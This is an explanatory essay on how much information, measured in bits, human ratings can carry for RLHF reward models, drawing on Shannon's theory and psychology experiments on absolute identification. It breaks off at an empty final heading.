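# How many bits of value information a human judgment can carry

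## What it means for a judgment to carry bits

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems, chiefly language models, on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it when people can recognise a good output but nobody can write down a formula for one. Each judgment, such as a choice between two answers, a score out of five or a thumbs up, carries only a little information. Information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures information in bits. One bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely alternatives. Measuring judgments in bits makes it possible to compare different forms of feedback and to ask whether raters, the people whose judgments developers collect, could ever supply enough information to determine what they value.

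### From judgments to behaviour

A round of RLHF typically starts with a rater reading a prompt and two outputs and picking the better output. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes interfaces that also record how strong the preference is, on a scale of five or eight grades from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The rating only compares the two outputs with each other, and both may be wrong.

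From a large collection of such choices, the developers train a reward model, a network that predicts a score for any output. Training pushes the score of the chosen output above the score of the rejected one. In the version that *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) builds on, training maximises log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the chosen and rejected outputs and σ is an S-shaped function that turns a difference in scores into a probability of being chosen. The developers then train the language model itself to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Raters never see most of those outputs. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, call the learned score a proxy reward, because the system optimises it in place of what the designer wants. What the proxy gets right about the raters' wishes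 comes mainly from their choices, which Lambert describes as capturing "a broad and diverse function via extremely limited interactions".

### Entropy and transmitted information

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, treated a message as a selection from a set of possible messages and ignored its meaning. The more possibilities there are, and the more evenly the probability spreads over them, the more uncertainty the message removes when it arrives. He called the measure of that uncertainty entropy. For an answer Y that takes each value y with probability p(y),

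H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, and a choice among four equally likely answers has 2 bits. If the four answers have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is only 1.75 bits, because guessing the most common answer is right half the time. If a rater gives every output four stars, the labels have zero entropy.

Entropy describes the answer alone. To find out what the answer reveals about the thing judged, one has to take away the part of its variation that is noise. Let V be the quality level that an output actually has and Y the rater's answer. The transmitted information, also known as mutual information, is

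I(V;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|V).

The last term is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain even if we knew the true level, and it comes from the rater's slips, moods and guesses. Shannon showed that the information the answer carries also equals H(V) − H(V|Y), the uncertainty about the level before the answer minus the uncertainty after it.

Suppose outputs come in four quality levels, all equally common, and a rater names the right level 70% of the time. The errors fall evenly on the three wrong levels, 10% on each. All four answers then turn up equally often, so H(Y) is 2 bits. Given the true level, the answer still has an entropy of

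H(Y|V) = −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.36 bits,

which leaves about 0.64 bits transmitted out of a possible 2. The rater is right far more often than the 25% that guessing would achieve, and still two thirds of the information has gone.

That looks like a large loss for a 30% error rate. Shannon explained it with a simpler case, a line that carries 1,000 binary digits per second and gets one in a hundred wrong. The line transmits 919 bits per second rather than 990, because the receiver doesn't know which ten digits are wrong and so can't be sure of any of them. The loss also depends on the pattern of the errors. If the rater in the example were still right 70% of the time but only ever confused level 1 with level 2 and level 3 with level 4, each answer would carry about 1.12 bits. Percentage agreement, the figure most often given in reports on labelling quality, would be the same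 for both raters.

A channel's capacity is the most information it can transmit under any mix of inputs. When the errors are as symmetrical as in the first example, the *Mathematical Theory of Communication* shows that the capacity is the logarithm of the number of answers minus the entropy of the noise, and that an even mix of inputs attains it. This rater's capacity is therefore 0.64 bits per judgment. An uneven mix can reduce the information transmitted well below that. If 90% of the outputs in a batch are at the top level and the rest are spread evenly over the other three, each judgment by the same rater transmits about 0.16 bits. The rater is just as accurate, but the level of each output is easier to predict before it is judged.

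### Why a label's entropy is not its information

The entropy of an answer is the most information it can carry, because noise can only reduce that amount. *STRIDE* (2026) uses this limit to argue that a pass-or-fail reward gives a language model at most 1 bit about its reasoning, however long the reasoning. A choice between two outputs also yields at most 1 bit, for the same reason.

A judgment can carry far less information than its entropy allows. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy but reveals nothing about the value of anything. Shannon gives the example of a line that sends 1,000 binary digits per second through noise so heavy that the digits received are independent of those sent. About half would still be correct by chance, so counting the correct digits would give a rate of 500 bits per second. But "flipping a coin at the receiving point" would do equally well, because the line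 transmits no information.

This has happened in real feedback collection. Researchers who teach robots from human choices often let an algorithm decide which two movements to show next. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) points out that one family of these algorithms can have a person compare a movement with itself. The person has no basis for choosing, so the answer is maximally unpredictable but reveals nothing about their preferences.

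A finer scale raises the limit on how much information an answer can carry, but not necessarily the amount it does carry. A slider with 101 positions allows up to 6.66 bits per answer. If the person moving it can only distinguish good outputs from bad ones, each answer carries at most 1 bit about quality, and the rest of the variation in the numbers is noise.

Bits also don't measure importance. A bit that settles whether a model should help with a poisoning counts the same as one that settles whether it should use bullet points. Picking one of eight candidates conveys at most 3 bits, but *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that a single bit is enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one.

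### Information about an output, information about a value function

The psychologists Lappin and Bell (2021) stress in *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* that information is a relation between two things, never a property of one. Asking how many bits a judgment carries therefore makes sense only once we say what the bits are about. In human feedback, an answer can carry information about both the output being rated and the rater's value function, and people often confuse the two. The value function is the rule, unknown to the learner, by which the rater ranks some outputs above others.

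Suppose a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two equally likely value functions, one that puts accuracy before brevity and one that puts brevity before accuracy. A rater compares a short, accurate output with a long, inaccurate one and picks the short, accurate one, as this rater would every time. The learner has read both outputs and was already certain of this choice, because it follows from either value function. If U is the value function and Y is the judgment, then H(Y) is zero and so is I(U;Y), which means the judgment gives the learner no information about which value function is right, even though it is perfectly reliable. Someone who had not read the outputs, and thought each equally likely to be better, would learn a full bit about the pair from the same judgment.

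If the pair is instead a long, accurate output and a short, inaccurate one, the candidates predict different answers, and a reliable answer provides the 1 bit needed to tell them apart. A rater who answers wrongly one time in ten would still transmit 0.53 bits per answer, more than any number of error-free answers to the previous question could.

Work on choosing questions for raters relies on this calculation. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) interprets the two terms of I(U;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|U) as the robot's uncertainty about the answer and the person's own uncertainty in giving it. A good question makes the first term large and the second small, so the robot cannot predict the answer but the person finds it easy to give. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) describes the same condition in terms of the learner's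 hypotheses, which should each be confident about the answer but disagree strongly with one another. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) still uses this criterion. The criterion also explains why answers tend to yield less information as training goes on. Once the remaining hypotheses agree on most pairs, the learner can predict most answers.

Some differences between value functions never show up in comparisons. Doubling every score that a value function assigns leaves every preference unchanged, so error-free choices can't reveal the scale. The learner has to fix it by convention, as *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) does. The scale doesn't matter if the goal is only to rank outputs.

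Real feedback mixes the two kinds of information. If the learner cannot tell which of two medical answers is accurate, a doctor's choice between them teaches it some medicine and perhaps nothing about the doctor's values. Psychologists' absolute identification experiments measure information about a stimulus. People name which of a known set of levels a single stimulus has, such as the loudness of a tone, and the experimenter knows the right answer because they set the level. Nobody knows the right answer for a rater's value function, so applying a laboratory figure to it requires further argument.

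### What later steps can lose

A rater's values shape their judgment of an output, the rater expresses that judgment as an answer, and training uses the answers to set a model's parameters. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models the first two steps and gives each its own capacity. The answer can carry no more information about the rater's values than the smaller capacity allows.

This is an instance of the data-processing inequality. If X affects Y only by way of Z, then

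I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z).

If two different sets of values lead a rater to the same inner judgment, no answer format or training algorithm can tell them apart afterward, because every later step starts from that judgment. *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) states that no post-processing can increase information. A later step leaves the amount unchanged only if it keeps everything in Z that bears on X.

Information can be lost when a rater records a judgment or when developers process it. People judging simple sensations transmit about 2.6 bits on average (the next section examines this figure). If they judged essays that finely, a thumbs-up button would discard more than half of the information. Lambert reports that in early work with the eight-grade preference scale, developers reduced the grades to a win or loss to train the reward model, which lowered the most each label could carry from 3 bits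 to 1. A rater with only a vague sense that an output is fine cannot add information by using a finer scale. Having to explain an answer might make the rater think harder, but that changes the inner judgment, and the inequality then applies to the new one.

Marklund and colleagues extend the argument to the reward model. They treat all the feedback as a message of k bits and prove that k must be at least as large as the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy. A hundred thousand pairwise choices hold at most 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes. A reward model trained on them may have billions of parameters, but it can have learned at most 12.5 kilobytes about the raters' values from those choices.

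The inequality covers only information that passes along the chain, but a language model learns from a vast amount of human writing before any rater judges its outputs. Cao's bound accounts for such outside information with a separate term for what the context already reveals about what people want. More judgments can also add information. Shannon proved that a noisy channel can deliver messages with an arbitrarily low error rate if the sender adds enough redundancy and stays below capacity. At 0.64 bits per judgment, identifying with near certainty which of four levels an output has takes at least four judgments, and in practice more. The judgments must also be independent, and repeated answers from one person with a fixed bias are not.

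### Per judgment and per minute

Shannon measured information either per symbol or per second, and the two measures can rank channels differently. A teletype with 32 equally likely symbols conveys 5 bits per symbol whether it prints one symbol a second or ten. For people, Lappin and Bell quote around 2.5 bits for an absolute judgment and about 5.75 bits per second from an experiment on how response times lengthen as the number of possible stimuli grows. These figures can't be compared directly, because the first is an amount per judgment and the second is a rate.

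*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) observes that the volume of feedback can be counted in queries or in the time each query takes. Suppose one rater spends two minutes comparing two long answers and transmits half a bit, while another spends ten seconds on a thumbs up or down and transmits a tenth of a bit. The comparison carries five times as much information per judgment, but the thumbs rating carries more per minute, at 0.6 bits against 0.25. A developer who pays raters by the hour should care about bits per minute, while one with only a few outputs worth judging should care about bits per judgment.

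## How finely people can judge on a single scale

A rater who gives an essay a score out of ten, with no other essay to compare it with, faces much the same task as a participant in an absolute identification experiment. In 1951, the psychologists Wendell Garner and Harold Hake applied Shannon's formulas to the answers in such experiments. Researchers have since published hundreds of estimates of the information transmitted, according to Nizami's *Memory model of information transmitted in absolute judgment*.

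### From a table of errors to a number of bits

The experimenter picks one quality, such as the loudness of a tone, and keeps everything else as constant as possible. They choose a set of levels, no closer together than the smallest difference people can detect, and number them from lowest to highest. Participants practise until they stop visibly improving. In the procedure Nizami describes, the experimenter also uses each person's practice answers to space the levels so that each is equally easy to tell from the next.

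Dodds, Donkin and colleagues (2009), in *Revising the limits of learning in Absolute Identification*, used 30 lines of different lengths. Each participant first saw the lines in ascending order, labeled 1 to 30. The lines then appeared one at a time without labels, and the participant clicked a number for each. The computer played a pleasant tone after a correct answer and displayed the correct number after a wrong one. The lines appeared in slightly different places on the screen each time, which made it harder to measure them against a landmark.

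The experimenter counts the answers in a confusion table. It has a column for each stimulus and a row for each answer, and each cell holds the number of times that stimulus received that answer. If nobody made a mistake, every cell off the diagonal would be empty. Let n_jk be the number of times stimulus k received answer j, n_j the total for the row, n_k the total for the column and N the number of trials. The transmitted information is then

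I = Σ (n_jk / N) log₂ (n_jk N / (n_j n_k)).

This is the quantity H(Y) − H(Y|V) from the previous section, with observed frequencies in place of probabilities.

Suppose a listener names four tones without error, which transmits 2 bits per judgment. The experimenter then adds four more tones within the same range. The listener names each of the six inner tones correctly 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of its two neighbours, each equally often. The lowest and highest tones have only one neighbour, so the listener gets those right 85% of the time. (Real participants also do better at the ends of the range than in the middle.) Eight tones could carry 3 bits, but these errors reduce that by 1.04 bits, so the listener transmits 1.96 bits, slightly less than with four tones.

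Irwin Pollack found much the same pattern in 1952, when he asked people to name tones that differed only in pitch. Listeners never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they made frequent mistakes with five or more and many with fourteen. The transmitted information rose with the number of tones up to about 2 bits, then gradually leveled off at about 2.5 bits, although fourteen tones could carry 3.8. Psychologists call this limit the listener's channel capacity per judgment. A capacity of 2.5 bits is enough to name about six tones without error, and adding more tones does not raise it. If there are 60 possible tones, the listener's answer narrows them down to about ten.

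People who can easily tell two tones apart when they hear one after the other still misname them when they hear one alone. In *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, Stewart, Brown and Chater call performance at naming single stimuli "surprisingly poor compared with discrimination of the same stimuli".

### The figures Miller collected

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller gathered the available measurements in his famous review, "The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two." The table lists his figures for stimuli that varied in one quality. The last column converts bits into the number of levels a person with that capacity could name without error.

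| Quality judged | Bits per judgment | Equivalent number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature of a line | 1.6–2.2 | 3–5 |
| Saltiness | 1.9 | 4 |
| Loudness | 2.3 | 5 |
| Brightness | 2.3 | 5 |
| Size | 2.2–2.8 | 5–7 |
| Pitch | 2.5 | 6 |
| Area | 2.6–2.7 | 6–7 |
| Length of a line | 2.6–3.0 | 6–8 |
| Direction of a line | 2.8–3.3 | 7–10 |
| Hue | 3.1 | 9 |
| Position between two marks | 3.2–3.9 | 9–15 |

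The loudness figure comes from Garner, who used between 4 and 20 intensities from 15 to 110 decibels. For saltiness, participants tasted up to 17 concentrations of salt in water. Hake and Garner asked people where a pointer lay between two marks and obtained 3.25 bits for position. A later repetition gave between 3.2 and 3.9 bits, depending on how long the pointer was visible. Touch gave similar results. With vibrators on the chest, a good observer could identify about four intensities, five durations and seven locations.

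Miller's best estimates averaged 2.6 bits with a standard deviation of 0.6. He equated the average with about 6.5 levels, although 2 to the power of 2.6 is closer to 6.1. The estimates do differ between qualities, but he found their similarity more impressive, since taste, hearing and sight have little else in common. *Data Analysis for an Absolute Identification Experiment* (Tan and Pizlo, 2002) gives a typical range of 2.3 to 3.2 bits, or five to nine levels, which matches Miller's seven plus or minus two. The exceptions it lists are absolute pitch, over-learnt stimuli, faces and anything that varies in several qualities at once.

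Psychologists were already using seven-point rating scales when Miller wrote, because they suspected that finer categories add little. Seven grades can carry at most 2.8 bits, slightly more than the average capacity he reported, so he thought the pitch results supported their intuition.

### Changes that made little difference

Spacing tones further apart barely helps people name more of them. When Pollack changed the range of frequencies by a factor of about 20, the transmitted information changed by only a small percentage. Even if a person can name five high tones in one session and five low tones in another, they start to confuse the tones when the experimenter mixes all ten into one series.

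Hake and Garner tested whether the answer format limited how finely people could judge. They showed people a pointer at 5, 10, 20 or 50 different positions. In one version, people could answer only with positions that might occur. In the other, they could give any number from 0 to 100. The two versions gave nearly identical curves, both with a capacity of about 3.25 bits. A scale from 0 to 100 can carry 6.66 bits, so roughly half of it went unused, even though people judge pointer position unusually well.

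The number of answers can still matter, because a scale with too few grades discards information. Nizami also cites several experiments from the 1950s and 1960s in which people generally transmitted the most information when the numbers of stimuli and answers were equal. Hake and Garner's result is evidence only that adding more answers to a scale won't make a coarse judgment more precise.

People judged slightly more precisely when they had more time. Pollack's laboratory showed people lines and shapes for either a fortieth of a second or five seconds. The longer view raised the information in their judgments from 2.6 to 2.7 bits for area, from 2.6 to 3.0 for length and from 2.8 to 3.3 for direction. If judgments of text behaved in the same way, a rater who spent longer on each score would gain some precision but give much less information per minute. But text takes time to read, and a rater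 who hasn't finished reading is missing part of the stimulus, unlike someone looking briefly at a line.

### How the estimates go wrong

All these figures are biased upward because they come from a limited number of trials. By chance, some cells of the confusion table fill up more than they would in the long run, and the formula counts this unevenness as information. It never returns a negative number, so errors in one direction don't cancel errors in the other. Even someone who guesses at random, and so transmits no information, will almost always produce a confusion table that yields a positive figure.

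If every answer can occur with every stimulus, the expected excess is approximately

(S − 1)(R − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits,

where S is the number of stimuli, R the number of answers and N the number of trials. For someone guessing among ten answers to ten stimuli, that comes to 0.12 bits after 500 trials and 0.012 after 5,000. The excess is smaller for a careful participant who only confuses neighbouring levels, because most of the table stays empty however long the experiment runs. Panzeri and Treves (1996) trace the idea of calculating this bias and subtracting it to a paper that Miller published in 1955, and they developed it for recordings from neurons.

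The excess grows with the size of the table. Dodds and colleagues had 900 cells to fill and only 540 to 630 trials per session, so they combined sessions in pairs before calculating the information. If an experimenter adds stimuli without adding trials in proportion, the growing bias could hide a decline in transmitted information and make it look like a plateau. Nizami argues that this has happened, and that the channel capacity of human judgment is "an illusion caused by sampling bias and wishful thinking". In Nizami's account, transmitted information peaks and then declines as stimuli are added, and the peak reflects how many items people can hold in memory.

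This objection affects the explanation of the limit more than its size. If the curve has a peak, that peak is still the most information a person transmits in one judgment. But the objection matters for designing rating scales, because if the curve falls after the peak, asking people to distinguish too many levels reduces the information they transmit rather than leaving it unchanged.

Pooling raters biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Suppose two raters judge outputs at four equally common quality levels. One gives each output the number of its level, and the other, who is more lenient, always gives one point more. Both are perfectly consistent, so each transmits 2 bits. If an analyst puts their answers into one table, every level appears to receive two different scores at random, and the transmitted information is measured as only 1.25 bits. The analyst can recover the missing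 0.75 bits by keeping track of who gave which score.

Miller warned that the figures from Pollack's laboratory for lines and shapes were probably slightly too low for this reason. They include the 1.6 bits for curvature, the lowest value in Miller's collection. Pooling may also help to explain why Dodds and colleagues give Garner's result for loudness as 1.62 bits, while Miller gives 2.3. Miller's figure takes into account differences among the listeners and the influence of each judgment on the next, both of which would count as noise in a pooled table.

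### People who exceed the limit

Absolute pitch is the ability to name the pitch of a tone automatically, without a reference tone. Miller mentioned evidence that a musically sophisticated person with this ability can identify 50 or 60 pitches accurately. That would take 5.6 to 5.9 bits per judgment, more than twice the ordinary capacity, and he admitted he couldn't explain it. Henry and Schmidt (2025) point to research in which adults got better at naming pitches, although many people have thought absolute pitch almost impossible to acquire after childhood. In one kind of task, adults quickly learned which note names went with which tones without trying to memorise them.

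For most other qualities, researchers long believed that practice made almost no difference, and Dodds and colleagues review the evidence. E. B. Hartman had people practise naming pitches for eight weeks, but they improved very slowly and never came close to perfect. In 1977 Weber, Green and Luce gave people 12,000 trials with six tones of different loudness and paid them for doing well, and their accuracy improved by 8.5%. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky practised on tones in a soundproof booth for days and hardly improved.

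Some of these experiments could not have detected a large gain in capacity. Six tones carry at most 2.58 bits, so even a perfect score in the 1977 experiment would have fallen just short of Miller's average. But people who had plenty of room to improve also improved only a little, which suggests that the number of tones wasn't the only limit.

Rouder, Morey and colleagues (2004), in *Learning in a unidimensional absolute identification task*, got a very different result with lines of different lengths. Two of the researchers practised identifying lines from sets of 13, 20 and 30, and a third person, who didn't know the purpose of the study, joined them for the set of 30. After a wrong answer, participants got a second try before seeing the correct one. One participant was nearly perfect within five sessions on the 13 lines and within four on the 20. Perfect identification of 20 equally common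 lines transmits 4.3 bits, so this person must have been well beyond the ordinary range. On the set of 30, the average proportion of correct answers rose from 0.42 to 0.70 over six sessions and showed no sign of levelling off.

Three participants, two of them authors, are weak evidence. Dodds and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 paid participants, who practised on the 30 lines for ten sessions, until they had seen each line 201 times. The six who had two tries at each answer gained 0.84 bits, and the six who had one try gained 0.76 bits. When the researchers measured learning per answer instead of per trial, the two groups learned at almost the same rate, so the second try doesn't explain the gain. Small samples can't easily explain it either, because they inflate the estimates at the start of practice as well as at the end, and the inflation should shrink as people's errors become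 less scattered.

The participants might have been using the edge of the monitor as a ruler. To rule this out, the researchers tested six more people in a dark room, covered the edges of the screen and replaced each line with two dots. A scatter of random dots then hid the stimulus before the answer buttons appeared. These participants learned more slowly but still gained 0.55 bits, and all six improved.

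*Multidimensional Scaling Methods for Absolute Identification Data* (Dodds, Donkin and colleagues, 2010) reports later experiments by the same group with more kinds of stimuli. After about ten hours of practice over ten days, 22 of the 58 participants exceeded nine levels, the top of Miller's range. The best performer with dots reached the equivalent of 12.6 levels (3.7 bits), the best with the angle of a line 10.4 (3.4 bits), and the best with the pitch of pure tones 17.5 (4.1 bits).

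These people may not have been judging a single quality. Stimuli that vary in several qualities let people transmit more, and a stimulus that varies in one physical respect may still vary in two as people perceive it. To test this for lines, the 2010 study had 27 students rate how similar pairs of lines looked, then checked whether placing the lines in a plane fitted the ratings better than placing them along a single dimension. A plane always fits at least slightly better, so the researchers compared the improvement with that for 1,000 simulated sets of ratings that had only one dimension plus noise. The improvement was about the same, which makes a hidden second dimension less likely for lines, though the method is poor at telling one dimension from two. A second dimension is more plausible for the tones behind the record of 17.5 levels, because higher tones also sound louder and psychologists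 generally regard pitch as having more than one dimension.

### What practice could do for raters

An experienced rater might therefore be able to use more than seven grades. Based on the laboratory figures, ten to thirteen would be a realistic target for the best people, and most would need fewer. People improved slowly in the 2009 experiments, by about 0.17 bits per 1,000 trials with two tries and 0.16 with one. At that rate, gaining one more bit would take about 6,000 judgments, which is feasible at a few seconds each but would take 200 hours at two minutes each.

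Among the 18 participants in the 2009 experiments, those who started out more accurate also gained more from practice, with a correlation of 0.57. Dodds and colleagues propose that learning requires a large set of stimuli and neighbouring levels that people can always tell apart. They think practice hardly helps with loudness because the range between inaudible and uncomfortably loud tones is too narrow to hold many clearly different levels. We don't know whether the quality of written answers is more like line length or loudness, but two raters who disagree about which of two similar essays is better don't have the clearly separated levels that this kind of learning seems to need.

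The laboratory participants also saw the same 30 stimuli repeatedly, and the computer corrected every mistake. Raters mostly judge outputs they haven't seen before, and a developer can correct them only by comparing their scores with a reference, such as an expert panel's scores. Raters who practise against such a reference may well learn to apply its standard more finely. Their scores would then carry more bits about that standard, but not necessarily more about the raters' own value functions.

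## Why the limit exists and what moves it

Johansson and Ulrich (2025) note in *A sequential model of two-choice intensity identification* that rats and pigeons, like people, find it much harder to identify the intensity of a single stimulus than to compare two. The limit therefore can't simply come from trouble with using numbers as names. The cause matters to anyone who collects ratings. If the mind has a fixed capacity for single judgments, no change to the rating session will get much more than 2.5 bits out of a score. If people judge each item against the last one, the order of the items and the examples on display will affect how much information a score carries. If precision takes effort that people ration, incentives should matter too.

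### A fixed capacity

The term "channel capacity" describes the plateau in transmitted information but doesn't explain it. Stewart and colleagues review several models that try to explain it. In one, by Lacouture and Marley, the mind converts each stimulus into a position between 0 (the lowest level in the set) and 1 (the highest), and turns that position into an answer with a fixed amount of noise. Five evenly spaced levels are 0.25 apart and ten are 0.11 apart, so the same noise causes far more mistakes with ten. Making the loudest tone louder doesn't help, because it is still placed at 1.

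The model explains the effects of stimulus order less well. In 1982 Luce, Nosofsky, Green and Smith played listeners the same tones equally often, but in sequences with different limits on how much the loudness could change between tones. In one sequence each tone was at most one step louder or softer than the last, and in another it was at least four steps away. Listeners told neighbouring tones apart best when the steps were small and worst when they were large, even after correcting for the fact that a small step leaves fewer plausible answers. A limit that applied to each judgment separately wouldn't produce this pattern. Lacouture and Marley could fit this pattern only by assuming that an answer becomes less variable just after someone has used it.

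Answers also lean toward the previous stimulus, an effect called assimilation. A tone seems softer than it is after a softer tone and louder after a louder one. Stimuli from two or more trials back have a weaker effect in the opposite direction, called contrast. When Ward and Lockhead left the stimuli out and had people guess, telling them the "correct" answer each time, the guesses still leaned toward the last correct answer. Stewart and colleagues knew of no identification experiment without strong effects of this kind, and none of the fixed-capacity models they reviewed explains them.

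### Judging each item by the one before

They argue that people never judge a stimulus by itself. A listener who has just learned that the last tone was number 6, and hears the new one as two steps louder, answers 8. Memories of earlier differences contaminate the judgment of the current one, which pulls answers toward the last item and pushes them away from those before it. Their model also reproduces the information limit and people's better performance at the ends of the range, but not their response times.

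In 1984, Donald Laming proposed a coarser comparison, in which people can judge only whether a stimulus is much less than the last one, less, equal, more or much more. Five outcomes carry at most 2.32 bits, which is close to the limit. In *Autocorrelation in category judgement* (2023), Laming tested the idea of relative judgment on four listeners, all current or incoming university students.

The listeners heard ten tones of the same pitch, from 50 to 86 decibels in steps of 4, about seven seconds apart. They made 3,000 judgments in each of three conditions, one condition a week, in two-hour sessions from Monday to Friday. In the first week, they did magnitude estimation, giving each tone any number in proportion to how loud it seemed. In the second, they identified each tone by a number from 1 to 10 without learning whether they were right. In the third, they did the same, but the screen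 showed the correct number after each answer. In every block of 100 trials, each tone followed each of the ten tones, itself included, exactly once.

This design gave Laming 30 examples of every pair of successive tones, and he calculated the correlation between the two answers for each pair. If listeners judged each tone independently, calling a 6 a 7 would not affect the next answer, and the correlation would be near zero. In the second week, the correlation was between 0.52 and 0.74 when the same tone came twice in a row. It fell as the difference between the two tones grew, and was sometimes negative for the most distant tones. A slow drift in how listeners used the numbers would not explain this fall, because it would make successive answers correlate whatever the tones were. Magnitude estimation gave the same pattern, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.91 for repeated tones. In the third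 week, when listeners learned the correct answers, the correlations were much weaker.

Laming's model of these answers is

Rₙ = Rₙ₋₁ + Bₙ(Sₙ − Sₙ₋₁) + εₙ,

where Sₙ is the number of the tone on trial n, Rₙ is the answer, εₙ is a random error and Bₙ is a multiplier that varies from one trial to the next. The listener starts from the last answer and adjusts it by the difference between the tones, but the size of the adjustment is unreliable. If σ_β² is the variance of Bₙ and σ_ε² the variance of εₙ, the variance of the new answer around its starting point is

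σ_β²(Sₙ − Sₙ₋₁)² + σ_ε².

The first term grows with the square of the jump, so large sets of levels lead to more errors. Suppose Bₙ averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and ignore all other error. After a jump of one step, the adjustment is typically off by a tenth of a step, and the answer is almost never wrong. When the highest of five tones follows the lowest, the typical error is 0.4 steps. About 11% of the time, the listener falls short by more than half a step and names the wrong tone. With ten tones, the jump from lowest to highest produces a mistake 29% of the time. Laming says identification starts to fail at four or five levels. That number depends on how much people's adjustments vary, which the model takes from the data, so the equation explains why there is a limit but not why it falls where it does.

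It also explains why spreading the tones out helps so little, since the errors grow with the spacing. Braida and Durlach had three listeners identify ten tones at spacings from 0.25 to 6 decibels. Laming gives the variance of their judgments as approximately 1.52 + 0.49 × (spacing)². By that formula, the typical error is five steps at the narrowest spacing, 0.81 steps at 3 decibels and 0.73 steps at 6. It never falls below 0.7 steps at any spacing, so the transmitted information levels off at about 2 bits.

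Four listeners is a small sample, and their results differed. One didn't show the usual dip in accuracy in the middle of the range, and part of the model did not fit two listeners' data from the third week. Laming himself advises caution in generalising.

### Is the last item all that people use?

Brown, Marley and Lacouture had found that people become more accurate after large jumps between successive stimuli. In *Is absolute identification always relative?* (2007), they argued that the model of Stewart and colleagues couldn't predict this without making its other predictions worse. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model could predict it when fitted to individual trials, but conceded that it underestimated the effect. The finding also seems hard to reconcile with Laming's account. Part of the explanation may be that the largest jumps always end near the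 top or bottom of the range, where overshooting does no harm because no further answers are available.

Guest, Adelman and Kent (2016), in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, tested how well people make the comparison that relative judgment seems to require. In one experiment, people named eight lines of different lengths and, in a separate task, picked out the line in a circular display that matched the one in the centre. In a second experiment, they named the size of the difference between each line and the one before, and did so badly. Their mistakes in naming lines were much more like their mistakes in matching than their mistakes in judging differences, which suggests that people compare a line with remembered examples of all eight. Laming points out that when the same line appeared twice in a row, people named it correctly 65% of the time but recognised that the length hadn't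 changed only 35% of the time.

These results count against any model in which people measure differences accurately. They count less strongly against Laming's model, which holds that people can't make absolute judgments of differences either. But they make it a serious possibility that people rely on remembered examples instead. The people from the previous section who learned to name 20 or 30 lines also support this explanation, since practice should build up such memories. Laming accepts that musicians who can name a pitch to within a quarter tone are making absolute judgments.

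Relative judgment also requires some long-term memory. When levels are unevenly spaced, a difference of a given size means one step in some parts of the range and two in others. Stewart and Matthews, in *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure*, agree that people must then remember how the categories are laid out, but argue that they needn't remember what each level looks or sounds like. There is very strong evidence that the previous item affects an answer, but it is still unclear whether people use anything else, and how much.

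### Precision at a price

Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, gives the lowest average penalty for errors that is possible when a channel transmits a limited number of bits. Sims (2016), in *Rate-distortion theory and human perception*, applied it to absolute identification. If perception has to lose some information, it should lose the distinctions that matter least, so people for whom near misses matter little should confuse neighbouring levels and rarely distant ones. Testing this requires an assumption about how much different errors matter to people. Assuming that all wrong answers are equally bad did not fit people's answers. A penalty function with a separately adjustable anchor for each stimulus fitted almost perfectly, but so many adjustable parts would help it fit almost anything. This approach also takes the capacity as given, so it describes the best use of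 2.5 bits but doesn't explain why the limit isn't higher.

*Analyzing Abstraction and Hierarchical Decision-Making in Absolute Identification by Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Lindig-León, Gottwald and Braun, 2019) describes an experiment in which people chose how precise to be. Eleven participants, including the lead author, watched moving dots trace an ellipse and judged how round it was. They could pick one of twelve narrow categories for 1 point, one of six wider ones for 0.8 or one of three very wide ones for 0.6, and got nothing if they were wrong. Some conditions made the ellipse harder to see, and others cut the time for answering from 5 seconds to 450 milliseconds. Both changes reduced the transmitted information, and people turned to the wider categories as the task became harder. A simple computer program identified every ellipse, so the display contained the information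 that people were losing. Their scores were about 70% efficient, measured against the best possible use of the information they did transmit.

In these models, a person has a certain amount of information capacity to allocate. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford (2026), in *Endogenous precision of the number sense*, argue that people also choose how much capacity to use. They showed 36 people clouds of dots for half a second and paid them according to how accurately they estimated the number. The number of dots ranged from 50 to 70, 40 to 80 or 30 to 90, depending on the condition. For the same cloud of 60 dots, the standard deviation of the estimates was 4.2, 6.8 and 8.4 respectively. People were less precise when the range was wider, but the loss of precision was smaller than expected if they fitted every range onto the same noisy internal scale. Under that account, extrapolation from the two narrower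 ranges gives a standard deviation of 9.7 for the widest.

Their explanation treats an estimate as the product of n noisy signals in the brain, each with a cost λ. When the range has width w, each signal has a precision of K/w², where K is a constant, so the expected squared error is w²/(nK). A person who minimises

w²/(nK) + λn

will use n = w/√(λK) signals. More signals are worth paying for when the range is wider, and the variance of the estimates then grows in proportion to w instead of w², as it did in the experiment. In a second task, people chose which of two series of numbers had the higher average. The same reasoning predicts that their imprecision should grow with w to the power 3/4, and the best-fitting power was about 0.8.

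This is good evidence against a fixed internal scale for numbers. It doesn't carry over neatly to loudness, where the errors of Braida and Durlach's listeners grew almost exactly as a fixed scale predicts once the tones were well apart. Perhaps people can increase their precision when judging some qualities but not others. Nobody seems to have tested whether they can do so when judging the quality of a written answer.

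### Bits per judgment are not a bandwidth

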